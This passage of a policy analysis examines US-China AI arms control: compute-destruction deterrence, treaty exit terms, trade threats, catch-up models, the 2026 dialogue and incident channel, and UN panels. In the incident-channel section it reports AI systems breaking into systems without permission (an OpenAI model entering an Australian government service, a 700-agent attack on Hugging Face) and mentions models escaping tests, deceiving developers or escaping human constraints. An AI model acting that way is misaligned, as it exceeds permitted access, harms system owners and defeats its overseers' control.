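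The *AI 2040* review also gives reasons to doubt that mutual destruction would be stable. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree about whether a dangerous advance in AI has happened. A country whose economy relied less on AI could also gain by triggering the destruction for unrelated reasons. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that hostage data centres invite a first strike or a seizure during a false alarm, since their owner may have to use them or lose them. These are serious objections to the part of Plan A that would slow Gan's clock.

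Other critics would restrict chips much more tightly. Plan A deliberately relies on more compute for progress and holds back better algorithms. A participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project announcement would instead limit the supply of compute and let algorithms improve, and guesses that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. In Gan's equations, a follower whose research capacity did not grow would take more than 12 months to catch up, and that time would not shrink as the pause went on. Tighter limits on chips would give up the economic growth that Plan A promises, and better algorithms could still raise research capacity without new chips.

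Plan A estimates a 5 to 20 percent chance that it, or something like it, will happen, and Friedman cites its estimate of a roughly 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman would start with crisis hotlines, notifications, shared tests for a few catastrophic abilities and limited access to civilian data centres. Those steps would not stop a race, but they would let the governments find out whether they could keep small promises before making large ones.

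### How an agreement would end

A pause with no agreed ending gives each side a reason to suspect that the other will decide when it ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how earlier treaties handled this, including those on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the ozone layer and the climate. None set conditions for ending the treaty once it had succeeded, and most specified only how a member could leave.

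Finke assumes a cap on training compute like the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with China and the members of NATO as parties. Governments could raise the cap in stages when they met a "relaxation condition". Finke judges the possible conditions by whether they track the real danger, whether they leave countries enough sovereignty, whether everyone can tell that they have been met, and whether there is a precedent. These aims conflict:

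| Way of ending the limits | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date, with a vote on renewal | Nobody can dispute the date | Developers can prepare to race as soon as it passes |
| Agreement among experts that development is safe | Depends on the danger itself | Governments may not accept the experts' judgement |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Governments are more willing to join | Members may dispute whether a withdrawal is legitimate |
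| No stated condition | Limits last until all parties agree to lift them | Limits may outlast the danger, and a trapped member may cheat |

Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safe development. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest such build so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond.

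Four months' notice may be too long if a country is training in secret. Between equal countries two years into Gan's pause, a secret programme could gain a lead worth 12 months of full-speed progress in 3.86 months. If that lead is decisive, and a country gave notice and began secret training on the same day, the others would restart a few days too late if they had to observe the cap until the notice ran out. An agreement could avoid this by freeing every party from the cap as soon as inspectors confirmed a violation.

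Enforcement would be weak in Finke's main case, where no country can switch off another's chips. The parties could impose sanctions or go to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. Finke thinks countries would comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputations. A stronger version would give each side a key that the other's AI data centres needed to keep running. That would allow quick punishment, but it would expose each economy to the other's bad faith, much as compute destruction would.

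### Second place, and the threat to trade

Salib and Simon Goldstein argued in October 2026 that China is likely to reject an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. They had already argued in March 2025, in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, that China's advances made collaboration the rational American response.

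A trade threat can strengthen an agreement by making the alternative worse. Suppose the threat lowered China's payoff in Gan's model by 0.3 whenever China was racing openly or had been caught cheating, and left the United States' payoff unchanged. China would then get 0.7 from a race instead of 1.0. A 28 percent chance of discovery would be enough to deter China, down from 32 percent, and cooperation could be sustained until about month 23 instead of month 18.9. Like compute destruction, the threat would not require anyone to resume a dangerous race.

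The weak point is the assumption that carrying out the threat would not harm the United States. According to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, China has reduced its dependence on the American market since the trade talks of Trump's first term and shown that it will withhold critical minerals and magnets. If carrying out the threat hurt both countries, Beijing might doubt that Washington would do it. A deal signed under pressure would also last only while the pressure continued.

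Chinese officials could raise other objections. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts a meeting in Beijing where the American columnist mentioned nuclear coordination between Washington and Moscow. A Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Friedman thinks Chinese leaders might understand the dangers of AI and still prefer a weaker system under their own control to a stronger one that exposed their research and limited the Party. They may also not believe they are losing. China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation, and the *AI 2040* review doubts that a few months' lag in AI models would persuade it to accept such intrusive inspections.

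Astral Codex Ten argues that China has an interest in an agreement because an enforced tie is better than losing, and adds that Chinese leaders share some of the fear of moving too fast. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, similarly holds that an agreement needs mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust. But many Americans would refuse a tie, and Anthropic's view that democracies must lead leaves little room for one. Friedman argues that the terms that make Plan A attractive in Beijing, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones most likely to lead Washington to reject it. Inspections cannot settle that dispute, because it is about the terms themselves.

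### How the starting gap changes the terms

Whether either side can accept a given set of terms depends on how far apart they are when they sign:

| Terms | If the United States is far ahead | If the two are nearly level |
|---|---|---|
| Both freeze at their present level | Washington has a long response window, but Beijing accepts second place | Beijing gives up little, but the response window is short |
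| Both may rise to a common ceiling | Beijing gains a great deal, and Washington gives up its lead | Washington gives up little, but the response window is short |

A large gap makes an agreement easier to protect and harder to sign. Gan finds a similar tension in the payoffs. If the leader would gain 55 percent of strategic control in a race instead of half, the follower has less to gain from cooperating, and the base date falls from month 18.9 to 10.8. At 60 percent it falls to 2.9. (Gan does not link these shares to the size of the lead, so the model cannot say which effect wins.)

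Neither government can be sure of the true gap. Suppose that the follower has a quarter of the leader's compute and learns nothing from the leader. Gan's equations then give these catch-up times at the start of a pause:

| True lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.8 months |
| 6 months | 8.0 months |
| 8 months | 9.6 months |

If Washington believed that the lag was eight months, it could accept inspections that took 25 months on average to find a breakout. If the lag was really three months, those inspections would have only a 17 percent chance of finding one in time, about half of what deterrence requires. Inspections designed for a three-month lag would have to find a breakout in 12.5 months on average, and in Gan's base case they would cost more than either country gains from cooperating. If inspections cost half as much, both countries would still benefit overall. Cheaper inspections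 therefore make an agreement possible even when the two countries cannot agree on who is ahead and by how much.

The United States could also try to widen its lead before signing an agreement, which Fist and colleagues recommend as a way to gain time and leverage in negotiations. In Gan's model, halving diffusion, for example through better security at American laboratories, lengthens the follower's catch-up time by 2.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, adds 1.3 months. Either would give inspectors more time, but China would be further behind when it signed and would have more reason to demand a common ceiling than a freeze.

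Negotiators could write terms that do not rely on one estimate of the gap. Gan suggests a detection standard that tightens as the pause goes on, or an earlier scheduled restart. The parties could also exchange test results for their unreleased models before choosing between a freeze and a ceiling. The side with more to hide would find this exchange hardest to accept, but the other side would learn something about the gap from its refusal.

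## What Washington and Beijing have agreed, and whether it can be checked

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks about AI, set up a channel for warning each other of incidents, and keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to American officials, they had also agreed that people must take part in major military decisions. None of these commitments limits how capable a model may become or how many chips a developer may use, so the inspections described earlier would have nothing to check yet.

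### From Geneva to Washington

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry. According to an analysis from Fudan University, that round was mainly diplomatic and scientific, whereas trade negotiators have mostly coordinated the talks of 2026. Trade officials already meet often, which makes their channel fairly stable, but the analysis predicts that their leading role will turn the talks towards trade matters such as export controls.

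In November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first such agreement between the two countries, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks for months beforehand.

Trump and Xi discussed AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Afterwards, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said they had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on it (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Lim and Kok report that the two sides did not formalise the idea at the time. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and said the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security.

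The formal commitments came days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' texts, which are nearly the same. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", both "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The two governments also promised a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

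The main difference is the name. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, not only for systems that surpass people. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports the White House's statement that both leaders agreed to use it. China's official list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), mentions no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout. The difference could matter if American officials came to reserve "SI incident" for the most advanced systems, because they might then not report an attack by an older model that Chinese officials would expect to hear about.

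According to the Chinese list, the two armed forces will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". It could matter for AI even if it doesn't mention AI, because a military officer may be the first to see the effects of an AI system's mistake.

### The Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent said Washington wanted the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement had listed neither subject.

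Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they were both very interested in superintelligence and thought at least minimal guardrails would be good, but that they had not discussed what "minimal" meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The next day Bessent described a more specific understanding to CNBC, saying the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (Reuters, carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

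China's published account of the meeting is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions, and it presents human control as Xi's proposal rather than a joint agreement. Official summaries are short, so these differences do not show that Bessent misreported the conversation, but the public evidence for the military commitment comes only from the American side.

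Neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese account gives any result of the exchange due in November. Two days before the summit, the governments had still not announced a date for the exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expects them to settle tariff matters there, and Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so that meeting is more likely to produce another bilateral statement than a wider rule.

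### What would count as a breach

A commitment can be checked only if the parties know what it forbids and somebody is able to see a violation. The agreements so far differ a good deal in both respects:

| Commitment | What it promises | What would breach it | Who could detect a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons (November 2024) | A human decides whether to use them | Letting software order a launch | Insiders or spies |
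| Dialogue (September 2026) | An exchange of views in or by November | Failing to meet | Both governments, immediately |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | A means of communication | Failing to set it up; whether silence after an incident counts is unknown | Both governments, for the channel itself |
| Guardrails (November 2026, Trump's account) | At least some minimal safeguards | Nothing, until someone defines them | Nobody |
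| Military decisions (November 2026, Bessent's account) | Human involvement in major military actions | Unclear, because "major" and "involved" are undefined | Insiders, spies, or investigators after an attack |

The dialogue is the easiest commitment to check, but it constrains the two countries least, because a government could attend every meeting and still develop AI as fast as before.

The nuclear promise is about conduct, but an outsider could hardly confirm that either country is keeping it. A missile looks the same whether a person or a program gives the order, and engineers could change the software without moving anything a satellite can photograph. The promise also allows a great deal of automation. A president who has ten minutes to act on an AI system's warning, and sees only the options it recommends, still formally makes the decision.

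Even so, the promise may hold without inspection. Neither leader wants a faulty program to start a nuclear war, whatever the other country does. The agreement therefore mostly records a choice each side would make anyway. It could still give officials in either country an argument against a general who wanted faster systems.

The same reasoning works less well for conventional weapons. An army whose drones wait for a person to approve each shot may lose to one whose drones fire without approval, so each side has a reason to break the rule. How much the rule would disadvantage an army depends on its wording, and Bessent gave three versions in one interview. In the first, quoted above, people must be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes. In the second, the technology must not be "autonomous for major military actions". In the third, "no major military operation should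 be launched without a human being involved". Under the third version, a commander could approve an offensive and then let drones choose every target for a month, which the first version would forbid.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. An agreed text would settle which version of the understanding applies, but it would not give either country access to the other's weapons software.

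### The incident channel

The channel is the most practical of the commitments. Some people have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The governments have published very little about how it would operate:

| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| Who may send an alert? | Either government |
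| About what? | In Bessent's description, a serious incident involving the sender's own models |
| How serious must it be? | No threshold; the American proposal in September mentioned threats to national security |
| How soon? | "Swiftly", with no deadline |
| Who staffs the channel? | Not announced |
| What must the receiver do? | Not announced |
| What must companies report to their governments for this purpose? | Not announced |

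Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show why the threshold matters. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual people's records. In July, a swarm of 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. Both incidents involved American models that broke into systems they had no permission to enter, but neither is known to have harmed China, so an American official could reasonably conclude that neither required a call to Beijing. If the first model had entered a Chinese ministry's computers instead, Chinese officials might have taken it for American espionage, and a prompt call could have prevented a crisis.

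In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche says the central gap is that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice and no common understanding of how to respond. As a result, one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Reporting also has a price. An alert about an unreleased model tells the rival that the model exists and something about what it can do. It may reveal which defences failed, how quickly the developer noticed, and that a leading company lost control of its own system. Suppose that *r* is the probability that the other government will notice the incident and mistake it for an attack, *L* is the loss from the crisis that would follow, and *C* is the cost of what the alert gives away. If an alert removes a fraction *s* of the danger, a government that cares only about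 these costs will send one when

*s* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose *L* is 100, *C* is 5 and *s* is one half. For a model that is spreading through Chinese networks, *r* might be 30 percent. The alert is worth 15, which is more than *C*, so the government sends it. For a model that escaped its test environment but never left the company's own computers, *r* might be 2 percent. The alert is worth 1, which is less than *C*, so the government keeps quiet. These numbers are invented, but most others would show the same pattern. Governments would mainly report what the rival was likely to discover anyway. The channel could therefore work well at preventing a war by mistake, while each side still learned little from it about accidents inside the other's laboratories.

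A large nuclear accident is harder to hide from other countries than an AI incident. In April 1986 instruments at a Swedish power station detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet government had announced the disaster, and later that year governments adopted a convention on early notification. No foreign instrument would detect that a model in a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia had deceived its developers, so the absence of alerts would not be evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

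Open-weight models are a further difficulty, because a criminal in a third country could download Kimi K3 and use it against an American hospital without Moonshot ever learning of it. Beijing could also deny that the incident involved one of "its" models. A government that receives an alert also has to decide whether to believe it, because the other government could launch a cyberattack deliberately and use the channel to call it an accident.

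Chinese and Singaporean specialists whom Lim and Kok interviewed cautiously favour the channel. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks it could become the two countries' first mechanism designed for AI crises, and argues that they need to recognise shared vulnerabilities but do not need to trust each other first. He recommends named contacts, a scheme for classifying incidents, and emergency procedures. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore asks whether anyone will use it. In 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Harjani also notes that the plan leaves out private companies, a serious omission because a developer will usually know about an incident before its government does.

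The two governments could fix much of this with little effort by publishing a threshold, naming the offices at each end and sending test messages every month. Each would then know whether the other answers, without having to disclose anything about its own models.

### What each government says it wants

The Trump administration accepts talks with China but opposes international control. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. He was firmer in Shenzhen, where he said he opposed strong regulation meant to hold the technology back and would not allow it, though he endorsed minimal guardrails the same day, BigGo Finance reports. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), he objects because regulation could harm innovation.

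Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has stated most clearly what the administration will not accept. He wrote that the United States is committed to dialogue, but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and he rejected "a globalist scheme of control". A serious argument for this position is that a world body would give a say to governments that have no frontier developers, and to rivals that would gain if American companies slowed down. Kratsios's objection would rule out the MIRI draft's coalition and probably Altman's forum. It does not obviously rule out mutual inspection by two governments, though nothing in the administration's statements suggests that it wants this.

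China's government speaks more warmly of international rules than Washington does. It issued a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai. At the White House in September, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). On 3 November, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system.

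In the same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay is good evidence that Party officials can now discuss loss of control openly, so it is harder to claim that only Americans worry about it. It is much weaker evidence that the leadership would accept a limit on training, let alone foreign inspectors.

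A government can support international bodies without supporting limits on frontier AI. Lim and Kok report that Beijing has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. An organisation that shared technology and set standards would help a country in second place, while a freeze would keep it there. Washington's resistance to global bodies and Beijing's enthusiasm for them therefore fit their national interests, and cannot be used to predict how either government would respond to a specific offer of equal, verified restraint.

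### What each side suspects

On 8 September, less than two weeks before the New York talks, the NSA and two other American agencies formally accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. The agencies thought this had probably happened with "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation "groundless". The charge gives American sceptics reason to expect that Chinese officials would use a dialogue on testing methods to learn more about American models. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead because this is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

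Chinese sceptics have a similar theory about Washington. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported, state media and commentators said Washington had sought the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They expected more American controls to follow, and Washington did tighten its chip restrictions on 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that China regards America's "zero sum" thinking as the main problem.

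Washington and Beijing each dismissed warnings about AI as attempts to help the other country. Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race. Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews. Each government seems to have judged the warnings by who would gain if people believed them, which is a poor way to find out whether they are true. Both sides had softened their tone by the end of September, and on 28 September China described the dialogue as an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)).

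### What the United Nations can assess

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that address both countries' concerns but depend on neither government. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research in a yearly report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together to discuss the report. Neither body covers military AI. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to appoint the panel's members, and the United States voted against.

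The panel has no access to company or state secrets, so it is better suited to improving capability assessments based on public information than to verification. It can compare published test results, examine open-weight models, collect reports of accidents, study how AI affects jobs or elections, and explain where experts disagree and why. It cannot measure an unreleased model, find out how a company divides its chips between training and inference, or tell whether a government has kept a promise about weapons.

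The panel could help the incident channel directly by proposing a scale for rating AI incidents, based on those that are already public. The International Atomic Energy Agency and its partners rate nuclear events on a seven-level scale, which lets officials in different countries describe an accident in the same terms within hours. Washington and Beijing could adopt a similar scale for their alerts without giving the United Nations any authority over their laboratories. But the American government voted against the panel and might prefer to draft the scale with China alone.
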